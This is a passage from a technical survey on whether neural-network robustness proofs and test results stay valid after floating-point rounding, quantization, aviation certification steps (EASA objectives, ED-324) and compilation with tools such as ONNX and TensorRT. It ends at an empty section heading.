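Szász and colleagues tested whether eight existing verifiers cover these cases, using networks deliberately built to behave normally in some runtimes and wrongly in others. A verifier passed if it never declared such a network robust on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

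| Verifiers | Change of precision | Change of order: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the passes in the medium test to luck, since none of the methods guarantees them. The failures in the hard test are less worrying in practice, because that network behaved normally in all eight runtimes they tried. The precision failures are more serious, because developers routinely change a model's number format.

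Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found false robustness proofs for ordinarily trained networks. They adjusted the brightness of real images until MIPVerify only just accepted them as robust. They then found images within the allowed distance that the network classified differently when run in PyTorch. PyTorch has several ways of computing a convolution, and they round differently, so each needed its own search. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions, but their own examples show that a different order of operations is enough to make a proof fail.

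### When rounding is too small to matter

An engineer could reply that these cases are contrived, because rounding errors are tiny beside the changes that a robustness proof allows. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this reply on a fast kind of verifier. It uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how quickly the top class's lead can shrink as the input changes. The verifier certifies an input if

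lead > *L* × *ε*

If the lead is 2.0, *L* is 5 and *ε* is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, which leaves 0.5. The true reduction is usually smaller, because *L* is a worst case. To make the certificate false, rounding errors would have to use up the remaining 0.5 plus the difference between 1.5 and the true reduction.

Murray searched for false certificates from a verifier whose own calculations are exact and formally proved correct. For three ordinarily trained FP32 image classifiers, Murray found none among the test images at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. There were false certificates for specially chosen inputs, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In FP16 the distances were 0.0004 to 0.009, much closer to changes that matter. The search could have missed some cases, but its results support the reply for these models in FP32.

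The reply fails if the rounding errors are large, and the verifier does not check their size. Murray altered the MNIST model's weights to make its rounding errors about a million times larger, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered model tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false. A developer who accepts weights from an untrusted source can't infer from normal accuracy that rounding is harmless.

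Murray's solution is to prove a limit on the rounding error as well. The new condition is

computed lead − *L* × *ε* − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0

where *E*₁ limits the error in the lead at the original input and *E*₂ limits it at every other input within the distance. The verifier calculates both by following the largest possible error through the layers. In the example above, *E*₁ and *E*₂ could add up to almost 0.5 before the certificate was lost. The error limits hold for any order of addition, so the verifier doesn't have to know which one the runtime uses.

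However, the limits are pessimistic, so some inputs lose their certificates. A developer can recover some of these certificates before deployment by also running the model in 64 bits and measuring how far the FP32 values are from the 64-bit ones. The table gives the percentage of test images certified.

| Model | Ideal arithmetic | FP32, worst-case limits | FP32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
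| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images contain more numbers, which makes the inputs, and therefore the possible rounding errors, larger relative to the change being certified. The network's size does not explain the loss, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 points on handwritten characters.

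The method certified nothing in FP16. The first CIFAR-10 layer adds 3,072 products, and multiplying that number by FP16's unit roundoff of 2⁻¹¹ gives 1.5, which is too large for a useful limit on the rounding error. Accelerators that add FP16 products at or near FP32 precision should allow much tighter limits, but Murray leaves that case to future work. The proof also assumes standard rounding after each operation, so it does not cover matrix units that cut off bits instead of rounding.

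Murray counts DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution, although it failed two of the tests by Szász and colleagues. They ran it in 64-bit arithmetic against a network that misbehaved in 32-bit arithmetic, which explains the precision failure but not the failure in the hard order test. ERAN, the toolkit that contains DeepPoly, also has a 32-bit mode, but on four of five image models that mode could verify at most 0.02 percent of the test images as both correct and robust.

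A more direct approach is to verify the program itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of code that lacks a property of the formula it implements. The function *x* / (|*x*| + 1) never decreases as *x* increases, but in FP32 the result falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.00000286. They ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, including complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent and a wrong one on 3 percent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

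### Proofs about integer arithmetic

In a fixed-point network, each number is an integer divided by a fixed power of two. With two fractional bits, the integer 3 stands for 3/4. Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition unless they overflow, so a verifier can model the network exactly. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete method for verifying quantized networks, which means it can settle every case given enough time. The method translates each multiplication, addition and discarded bit into a logical formula. A solver then searches for an input that would change the class, and if none exists, the network is robust.

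The team used it to show that robustness does not improve steadily with more bits. In a small example, a network multiplies the input 1.5 by 0.5, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies the difference by 1.5. After each multiplication, it discards the bits that do not fit.

| Fractional bits | After the first multiplication | After the subtraction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
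| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A detector with a cut-off of 0.3 would accept this input at one or three bits but reject it at two. A proof for the three-bit version therefore could not be relied on for the two-bit version.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared proofs for an ideal MNIST classifier with the exact results for its quantized copies. The classifier had 890 neurons, including its inputs, and the comparison covered 244 images.

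| Total bits | Ideal network robust, copy not | Copy robust, ideal network not |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 6-bit figure mostly reflects lost accuracy. The counts appear to treat every misclassified image as not robust, and the 6-bit copy misclassified 26.6 percent of the unaltered images. At 8 bits, the 2.9 percent is seven images. Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10, so the irregular pattern also occurs in a trained network. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similar reversals in small classifiers and suggests that they affect properties already close to failing.

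Exact verification can also reveal changes that an accuracy test misses. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, then calculated the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who were identical except for gender. The difference was 15 points when the network was quantized to 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, although the average prediction error hardly changed.

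These proofs depend on the verifier using the same rounding and overflow rules as the chip. They also take a long time to compute. The median time for one MNIST image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost nine hours at 10 bits. With a network of 2,238 neurons, the solver finished within the 16-hour limit only at 6 bits.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) describes a verification method that is several orders of magnitude faster on robustness problems, and proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard in general. The corresponding problem for common ideal networks is NP-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) extends this kind of result to networks that process graphs. Better software may handle larger networks, but it probably can't verify every network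 quickly.

### Bounding the difference between a network and its copy

Instead of verifying the copy from scratch, a developer can try to prove that it stays close to the original. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, define a quantization error bound as a number *e* such that

|copy(*x*′) − original(*x*′)| < *e* for every allowed input *x*′ near *x*

The network in the paper's smallest example has two inputs. Each can stay at its starting value or move one step up or down, which gives nine combinations. The largest difference is 0.067 with 4-bit weights and activations, and 0.044 with only the weights quantized.

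For larger networks, QEBVerif first computes an interval, layer by layer, for the difference between the original network and its quantized copy. This interval is tighter than one found by calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting, because the two networks respond similarly to the same input. If the interval is still too wide, the tool turns the question into an optimization problem and gives it to a solver.

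Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST classifiers and on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, at 4 to 10 bits. The interval stage alone proved the bound in 60 percent of tasks, and the full method settled 89 percent, each within an hour. Those percentages exclude the largest network, which has 4,890 neurons and about 4 million weights. For its 8-bit copy, the interval stage proved only 27 of 150 bounds.

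A developer can use a proved bound and the 2*d* rule to extend a robustness result from the original to the copy. If every class's score in the copy is within 0.067 of its score in the original, a class that leads by 0.134 in the original stays ahead in the copy. But in its classification tests, QEBVerif bounds only the score of the class that the original chose. Another class's score could rise by more than 0.067, so the developer would need bounds for the other classes too.

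Murray notes that methods of this kind, including one that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2025, assume exact real arithmetic for both the original network and its copy. The developer's test scores, however, came from a floating-point version of the original. To connect the copy with the version that was tested, the developer would also have to bound the tested version's rounding error.

The size of today's models limits all of this work. Murray's largest network has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and the method certified inputs to it in milliseconds on a laptop. Other researchers have applied Lipschitz certification to billion-weight models, but only by assuming ideal arithmetic.

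## How aviation carries verification from the trained model to the aircraft computer

An aircraft manufacturer that tests a neural network on its training servers has to show that the results still hold on the aircraft's own computer. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives official guidance on how to do this in its *Concept Paper* on machine learning. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. The paper is not a regulation, but EASA can refer to it when setting the conditions for approving a particular product.

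### EASA's objectives for the implementation

The paper sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Twelve of them, IMP-01 to IMP-12, cover implementation, in which engineers turn the trained model into a program for the target.

The applicant first writes the requirements for the implementation (IMP-01), including the expected score on the test data, the worst-case running time, the memory available, and the tolerances for comparing the implementation's outputs with the trained model's. EASA gives no figures for these tolerances, so the applicant must propose them. The applicant then validates these requirements and the description of the trained model (IMP-02), and reports any new requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole system and its safety assessment (IMP-03).

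Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every change made to the model after training, the tools that make it, and its effect on the model's behaviour. Some changes only remove parts that the aircraft does not need, such as the gradients used in training. Others adapt the model to the target. At this stage EASA allows, for example, a change of arithmetic, such as a switch to fixed-point numbers, and Winograd algorithms, which compute convolutions with fewer multiplications. The outputs must stay within the tolerances. If an optimization changes the model's behaviour or performance, the applicant has to move that optimization back to the training stage and verify it there.

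A tolerance on average error alone would be too weak for this purpose, because the worst-case error can grow while the average hardly changes. This happened in Giacobbe and colleagues' network for predicting students' scores.

IMP-05 requires the applicant to develop the software and hardware under suitable aviation standards. EASA expects existing standards to work for many chips, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, but says GPUs and other AI accelerators will need new guidance. Its reasons are that parts of these chips can interfere with one another in very complex ways and that the chips may not process work in a deterministic order. Both can make running times hard to predict. The undocumented rounding of GPU matrix units also makes it harder to set a tolerance.

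The next three objectives determine how far the applicant can rely on the original test results. Under IMP-06, the applicant verifies that no conversion, optimization or coding step has harmed the model's stated properties, which the applicant must first list. EASA expects this objective to need special methods, such as formal proofs, but current proof tools can handle only fairly small networks.

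Under IMP-07, the applicant compares the platform used for training with the one used to verify the implementation, and assesses whether differences such as another mathematical library could affect the model. EASA waives this objective if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the aircraft computer. This follows the logic of conventional aircraft software, since a comparison between machines is unnecessary when all the evidence comes from the computer used in flight.

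IMP-08 requires the applicant to run the implemented model on the test data, explain any difference between its metrics and those of the trained model, and pass the results to the safety assessment. Other objectives require new checks of how well the model performs with noisy inputs (IMP-09) and in adverse conditions (IMP-10), tests of the model inside the larger system (IMP-11), and confirmation that the verification is complete (IMP-12).

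A new test score would not be enough without IMP-06, because flips in opposite directions can leave the score unchanged. But IMP-06 covers only the properties that the applicant has listed, so the flips could still go unnoticed if the only listed property is average accuracy.

EASA is also preparing binding rules. It published its first proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA accepted comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems (EASA, 2026).

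### A precise description of the trained model

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly writing a more detailed process. EUROCAE calls the draft standard ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains how the draft divides the work. Data scientists first train a model in a framework such as Keras and verify it against the true answers. Other engineers then build and verify the version for the aircraft. The machine learning model description links the two stages by specifying the trained model independently of the framework. It contains the operations, the connections between them and the weights, but not details such as the learning rate, which matter only during training.

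Without such a description, the engineers would have to treat the framework's code as the specification. That code changes regularly, and two frameworks can define the same layer differently, as Keras and PyTorch do with padding in max-pooling layers.

Gauffriau and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, took three requirements from an earlier draft of the standard:

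- The description needs a formal meaning that does not depend on any framework.
- Engineers must know in advance which chip will run each part of the model, and when.
- The implementation must follow the usual aviation standards. A person must be able to trace the generated code back to the model, and engineers must be able to calculate its worst-case running time.

The description of the trained model is based on NNEF, a public format for neural networks. Each line of text defines one operation and lists all its inputs and settings. The line for a pooling layer, for instance, gives the padding on every side. Activation functions have their own lines instead of being included in the line for a convolution.

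NNEF did not formally define when each operation may run, so Gauffriau and colleagues added a definition using Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the data that are ready. An operation can run when all its inputs have tokens. Running it removes those tokens and places new ones on its output.

These rules matter when engineers spread a network over several processors. One board the team discusses has ARM processor cores, a GPU and an FPGA. Aviation standards treat the program on the ARM cores as a software item and the FPGA's circuit as a hardware item, each with its own development process. Gauffriau and colleagues show formally that a divided network, including the exchanges of data between its parts, behaves like the undivided one. Their result covers the flow of data between operations but not how each chip rounds within an operation, because NNEF defines the operations as mathematical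 functions.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that under the draft standard, engineers have to assess an implementation's fidelity to the trained model after integrating the items, rather than one item at a time. For example, a program and a circuit might each stay within a tolerance of 0.01 while their combined error exceeds the limit for the whole model.

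The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on the draft. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the web page of *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group responsible, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

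The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and it will exclude the two most critical classes of function, A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard may come too late to support its new rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process rather than on evaluating the deployed model, and it expects specific evidence that the deployed system meets its requirements. Meanwhile, the FAA has dealt with early projects individually. For instance, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

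### Four levels of replication

The draft standard requires an implementation to preserve the meaning of the trained model but leaves applicants some freedom to interpret this. Gauffriau and colleagues took it to mean exact reproduction. Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, accept an implementation that meets every limit the trained model met. They distinguish four levels of replication, each including those above it in the table.

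| Level | What the specification adds | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical functions on exact numbers | Number formats and everything below |
| SL1 | Number formats, and the result when a number is out of range | Order of operations, approximations of functions |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations | Use of registers and arithmetic circuits, rounding |
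| SL3 | The hardware that performs each operation, and its rounding | Nothing: the outputs are bit-identical |

An SL1 description of an 8-bit model, for example, has to define what happens when the program adds 1 to 127, the largest number in the format. An SL2 description specifies the reduction order and how the program approximates functions such as the exponential, which programs usually calculate as a series of additions and multiplications.

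Even with all of this fixed, a compiler can change the result. Some processors keep intermediate results in registers with extra precision. If the program runs out of registers, the compiler moves some results to memory, which rounds them. An SL3 specification has to settle these details too.

While a trained model runs in its framework, the framework, libraries and chip fully determine it down to SL3. Much of this information is lost when engineers export the model. Valot and colleagues used ONNX, a widely supported exchange format, which they place at SL0. ONNX records the number formats but does not define what happens when a result is out of range, so it falls short of SL1. The tools that turn an ONNX file into a program then set the order of operations and the approximations, which may differ from those of the training framework. A working group has started on a stricter version of ONNX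 for safety-related systems.

An applicant could restore the match by working out exactly what the framework does and reproducing it. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the result would apply only to one version of the framework. They mention an earlier attempt by Gabreau and colleagues, which proved costly because so many components affect the trained model's outputs. The applicant could instead repeat all the verification on the target, as EASA's waiver for IMP-07 envisages. Valot and colleagues propose an alternative that requires neither.

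### An error budget for each measure

For each test input *i*, let *δ*ᵢ be the trained model's error (its output minus the true value) and *ε*ᵢ the replication error (the target's output minus the trained model's output). The target's total error is *δ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ.

The designer sets a limit for each measure of performance. If the trained model does better than the limit requires, the implementation can perform worse than the model by up to the difference. Valot and colleagues work out the largest replication error *ε* that keeps the implementation within this margin.

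The calculation is simplest for the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

average of |*δ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ| ≤ average of |*δ*ᵢ| + *ε*

For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, the limit on mean absolute error is 0.07 and the trained model's error is 0.053, which leaves 0.017 for replication error. If no replication error is larger than that, the target's mean absolute error can't exceed 0.07. A trained model already at its limit would leave no room for replication error, so this argument would require bit-identical outputs.

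The method separates the work of two teams. The data scientists need the true values to measure the trained model and calculate *ε*. The implementation engineers need only some inputs, the trained model's outputs for them, and *ε*. They do not have to know the true values or even which measures the designer chose.

Classifiers need a different calculation, because accuracy changes in steps as individual answers flip. Valot and colleagues apply replication errors of various sizes to the logits and record the lowest accuracy each size could cause. The engineer then looks up the largest error that keeps accuracy above the limit. By the 2*d* rule, a correct answer with a lead of 0.5 is safe if no logit changes by more than 0.25.

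For object detectors, they calculate how much a predicted box's score could fall if its corners moved in the worst direction. A common score is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 50 pixels, and the predicted box shares one corner with it but measures 90 by 40. The ratio is 3,600 / 5,000, or 0.72. If the opposite corner moves inwards by 5 pixels in each direction, the predicted box shrinks to 85 by 35 and the ratio falls to 0.595. A tester who requires a ratio above 0.6 would then count the detection as a miss.

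### Two helicopter networks on a PowerPC computer

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two networks trained in Keras in FP32, a weight estimator and a network that computes the loads on a helicopter. The weight estimator takes 20 measurements at each of 16 points in time and outputs one number. It has three bidirectional LSTM layers, which process a sequence forwards and backwards, followed by an ordinary layer. The load network consists of three ordinary layers. The team verified the weight estimator on 4,288 samples and the load network on 2,000.

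The table shows six of the eight limits for the weight estimator.

| Measure | Trained model | Limit | Largest replication error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | at most 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Bias (average error, with its sign) | −0.017 | at most 0.03 either way | 0.012 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.079 | at most 0.09 | 0.009 |
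| *R*² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |

*R*² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so perfect predictions score 1. Valot and colleagues use the smallest allowance, 0.008, as the margin for the whole network. For the load network, the smallest allowance is 0.015, which also comes from *R*².

The allowance for percentage error is not directly comparable with the others because the team calculates it relative to the trained model's prediction. It is 0.9 percent of that prediction, not 0.009 in the units of the output. The ratio of the two average errors, 0.053 / 0.079, suggests that typical outputs are around 0.7, which would make the allowance about 0.006 in those units. The percentage limit may therefore be stricter than the 0.008 taken from *R*².

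The target was an NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems. Two open-source tools, onnx2c and acetone, translated the load network from ONNX into C code. None of the open-source tools the team considered could translate the weight estimator's LSTM layers, so the engineers rebuilt the estimator by hand in Scade, a design tool for critical software that generates C code. They compiled all the programs for the PowerPC without optimization.

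Only FP32 versions ran on the PowerPC. To test other formats, Valot and colleagues modified ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX models, and ran it on an Intel server. The table gives the largest replication error on the verification samples and the team's verdict.

| Version | Weight estimator (margin 0.008) | Load network (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, server | 0.0000006, pass | not listed |
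| FP32, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| FP32, PowerPC | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass (both tools) |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| FP16, server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| BF16, server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

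The FP32 programs on the PowerPC are far inside both margins. The small error is also good evidence that the engineers rebuilt the weight estimator correctly by hand, since a wrong parameter or a missing operation would usually have caused a much larger error.

The 64-bit version (FP64) is hardly closer to the trained weight estimator than the 32-bit versions are, because the trained model has its own FP32 rounding errors and a more precise program does not reproduce them. Greater precision helps only until those errors become the main source of the difference.

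For the same reason, an applicant who wants to use an FP16 version on the aircraft would still have to measure its replication error on the processor that will run it. These results show only how much the format changed the outputs on an Intel server.

### A gap in the squared-error budget

The margin of 0.008 rests on a formula that does not cover the worst case. The target's mean squared error is the average of (*δ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ)², which expands to

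average of *δ*ᵢ² + average of *ε*ᵢ² + 2 × average of *ε*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ

The first term is the trained model's own mean squared error, and the second is at most *ε*². Valot and colleagues use a limit of 2*ε* × |bias| for the cross term. This limit can be too low, because positive and negative errors cancel in the bias but need not cancel in the cross term. In the worst case, every replication error has the same sign as the trained model's own error, and the cross term reaches 2*ε* × mean absolute error.

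Suppose the trained model makes two predictions with errors of +0.05 and −0.05, so the bias is zero and the mean squared error is 0.0025. If the replication errors are +0.01 and −0.01, the total errors become +0.06 and −0.06, and the mean squared error rises by 0.0011 to 0.0036. The published formula allows for an increase of only 0.01² = 0.0001. The formula with the mean absolute error gives 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0011, which equals the actual increase.

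The same cross term appears in the budget for *R*², so the correction changes the margin for the whole network. The published, rounded figures for the weight estimator are enough to recalculate it:

- *R*² may fall by 0.841 − 0.83 = 0.011.
- The variance of the true values is 0.005 / (1 − 0.841), or about 0.0314.
- The mean squared error may therefore rise by 0.011 × 0.0314, or about 0.00035.
- With the bias, *ε*² + 2 × 0.017*ε* = 0.00035, which gives *ε* ≈ 0.008, as published.
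- With the mean absolute error, *ε*² + 2 × 0.053*ε* = 0.00035, which gives *ε* ≈ 0.003.

The largest replication error in FP16 was also 0.003. An error of that size could lower *R*² to 0.8306 in the worst case, just above the limit. But the published figure is rounded, so the actual error could be nearly 0.0035, which could lower *R*² to about 0.829, just below the limit. Rounding in the other figures also means the corrected margin could be anywhere from about 0.0027 to 0.0037. FP16 is therefore a borderline case for this network. The FP32 program on the PowerPC is unaffected, because its largest error is still more than 4,000 times smaller than the corrected margin.

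The worst case is unlikely in practice. Rounding errors have no obvious reason to share the sign of the model's own errors, and if the two are unrelated, most of the cross term cancels, so the FP16 version probably meets the *R*² limit. However, the method is meant to guarantee this without comparing the target's outputs with the true values, and the published formula does not guarantee it. Some implementation errors could also correlate with the model's errors. For instance, a format that clips large outputs would increase the error wherever the trained model already underestimates large values.

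The corrected formula may also explain why Valot and colleagues mark BF16 and 14-bit integers as failures for the load network, even though each has a largest error of 0.01, below the stated margin of 0.015. For this network, the mean squared error is allowed to rise by 0.021 × 0.002 / (1 − 0.821), or about 0.00023. Using the mean absolute error of 0.033 in the cross term gives a margin of about 0.0034, which would produce every verdict in the table.

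That does not prove the team used the corrected formula for the verdicts. Applying the weight estimator's margin of 0.008 to the load network by mistake would produce the same verdicts. Or the table may cut off digits instead of rounding, so "0.01" could stand for 0.018. With the corrected margin, both versions fail whichever explanation is right.

### The largest error in a sample

The guarantee requires that no replication error exceed *ε*, but the tests show only the largest error among the inputs the engineers tried. Valot and colleagues used the verification samples for simplicity and left proving the maximum error to future research.

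The engineers don't really need the budget on those samples, because they have the target's outputs and the true values and could calculate the target's mean absolute error or *R*² directly. The budget becomes useful when they compare the two versions on inputs with no known answers, or want to draw conclusions about inputs they have not tried. But the largest error in a sample is weakest as evidence in these cases.

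If a share *p* of inputs exceeds the margin, the chance that *n* independent samples include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 4,288 samples and a *p* of 7 in 10,000, that chance is about 5 percent. The weight estimator's test could therefore have missed a problem that affects fewer than 7 inputs in 10,000, and the load network's smaller test could have missed one that affects fewer than 15 in 10,000. Samples from the same flight may also resemble one another, which would reduce the effective number of independent samples.

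This matters more the closer the observed errors are to the margin. For the FP32 weight estimator on the PowerPC, an untested input would have to produce an error thousands of times larger than any in the sample to exceed the margin. Ordinary rounding is unlikely to do that, though an overflow or a compiler fault might. For FP16, a slightly larger error than those observed would be enough.

Valot and colleagues suggest that the model description could state a probability as well as a margin. The engineers would then have to show that errors exceed the margin less often than a given rate. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, they would need to test about 30,000 independent inputs and find no error above the margin. Since the comparison requires no true values, they could generate these inputs by computer. They would still have to decide which inputs to generate, because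 a rate measured on random numbers might not apply to real flights.

A proved limit on rounding error, like those Murray calculates, would cover every input in a region without sampling. Until such a proof is available for a particular network and processor, the strength of the evidence depends partly on which inputs are tested. Valot and colleagues therefore question whether the test data that EASA specifies in IMP-08 are sufficient, or even appropriate, for verifying an implementation. Data scientists choose those data to represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, but the largest rounding errors may come from quite different combinations of numbers.

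## Testing the compiled model on the embedded device

Makers of cameras, drones and industrial sensors give the trained network to a chip vendor's tools, which turn it into a program. They rarely specify every addition the network performs, a level of detail found in the strictest aviation descriptions. ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, is a good example because chip makers use it to compare hardware.

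### Export to an exchange format

An engineer first exports the network from its training framework to a format such as ONNX or TFLite. This usually works for ordinary networks at full precision. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) tested 34 strict FP32 conversions, and all of them reproduced every decision of the original network.

Less common operations cause more trouble. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tried to move four models from a Mac to a Qualcomm RB3 development board. Each model returns a probability for every answer on a list instead of writing text. One used an operation for solving linear equations that the ONNX exporter did not support, and replacing that part of the network would have meant testing a different model. Another used an unsupported attention call, which the team rewrote.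 The exported version chose the same answers as the original on all ten trial questions, but on two of them its probabilities differed by more than 0.001, the limit the team had set in advance. The largest difference was 0.00207, so they did not run that model on the board.

A faulty conversion can also be mistaken for a weak model. Michelson and colleagues' first 4-bit copy of Gemma 3n, made from FP16 weights, produced "not a number" instead of logits on all six requests they checked. A copy made from BF16 weights worked. FP16's narrower range could explain the failure, though the team does not identify the cause.

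Engineers can catch such faults by running the same inputs through both files, checking that every output is a finite number and comparing the results. They have to choose the tolerance themselves. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) found that the converters' own test suites had little in common with the models that failed, and called for research into how much error is acceptable.

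### Merging operations

The tools then merge neighbouring operations to save time. In ResNet-50, a batch normalization step follows each convolution. In its simplest form, it subtracts one fixed number from the convolution's output and divides by another. If a convolution multiplies its input *x* by 0.5, and the normalization subtracts 0.3 and divides by 0.2, the two steps become one:

(0.5*x* − 0.3) / 0.2 = 2.5*x* − 1.5

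The merged formula is mathematically equivalent, but the rounding differs. The stored weight is now 2.5 instead of 0.5, so a hash of the original weights no longer matches the weights on the device. Merging can also make quantization less accurate. The multiplier (5 here) varies between channels, and a channel with a large multiplier gets large weights. If all the channels share a scale, those large weights make the rounding steps coarser for the other channels.

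An engineer can find where two versions diverge by comparing them layer by layer. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra did this with their small FP32 classifier on a Raspberry Pi. They truncated the network after each of its 12 layers and ran each truncated version with two sets of kernels. After the first convolution, only 2.56 of the 23 stored significant bits agreed on average. At the output about 15 agreed, and in their larger test no image changed class. A layer comparison can therefore locate the source of a difference, but requiring close agreement at every layer would have rejected a harmless change.

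### Quantization and the choice of calibration images

The engineer then quantizes the network, usually using calibration images. When Rane converted ResNet-50 to 8 bits with ONNX Runtime, accuracy fell by only 0.15 points, but 4.07 percent of decisions changed. Two copies made with the same recipe but different calibration images differed on 3.44 percent of decisions. An engineer who repeats the quantization with new images creates a new variant, even if nothing else changes.

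Rane recommends checking the converted model's decisions on the 200 training inputs where the original model's top class has the smallest lead. The engineer picks these difficult inputs before any conversion. Checking them revealed changes in all 46 conversions that altered at least 0.5 percent of decisions, and no changes in the exact FP32 conversions. A random set of 200 inputs would be much less sensitive, with a 37 percent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of missing a conversion that changes 0.5 percent of decisions.

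The difficult set shows that something changed, but it overstates how often changes occur. It also relies on changes being concentrated among close decisions. They were for the recipes that preserved accuracy, but not for two mobile networks whose accuracy collapsed at 8 bits, though an ordinary accuracy test would detect such a collapse.

### Compilation with TensorRT

A compiler next turns the file into a program for a particular chip. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for its GPUs, produces a file called an engine. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, it selects the fastest available kernel for each layer on the target GPU. The choice can vary between runs, as with the autotuners in Cooper and colleagues' tests, so two engines built from the same file will typically not give bit-identical results, as NVIDIA's *Precision Control* warns.

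Developers can save the compiler's choices in a timing cache and reuse them. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing Builder Performance*, the cached timings are specific to the device, the versions of TensorRT and CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming platform), and some build settings. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 10.14.1* documentation also lists a known issue in which the same cache may not always reproduce the same engine. Testing one engine file and shipping that same file is safer than rebuilding it for release.

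By default, an engine works only with the TensorRT version, type of GPU and operating system it was built for. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*, the runtime refuses to load an engine if the TensorRT version or the GPU's compute capability, a number that identifies its architecture, does not match. If the GPU has a different number of processors or a different cache size, the runtime only issues a warning. An engine built on an RTX 4080 can therefore run on an RTX 4090, usually without functional problems and with only a small loss of speed. Developers can relax the version and architecture checks when they build an engine, but this may make the engine slower.

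Engineers also need to check the number format. Since version 11.0, TensorRT has required the model file to specify the format of every value, and it follows that specification. But it still has a setting that allows TF32 multiplication for values labelled FP32, so an engineer who reads only the model file could miss this loss of precision.

### Comparison on an ST microcontroller

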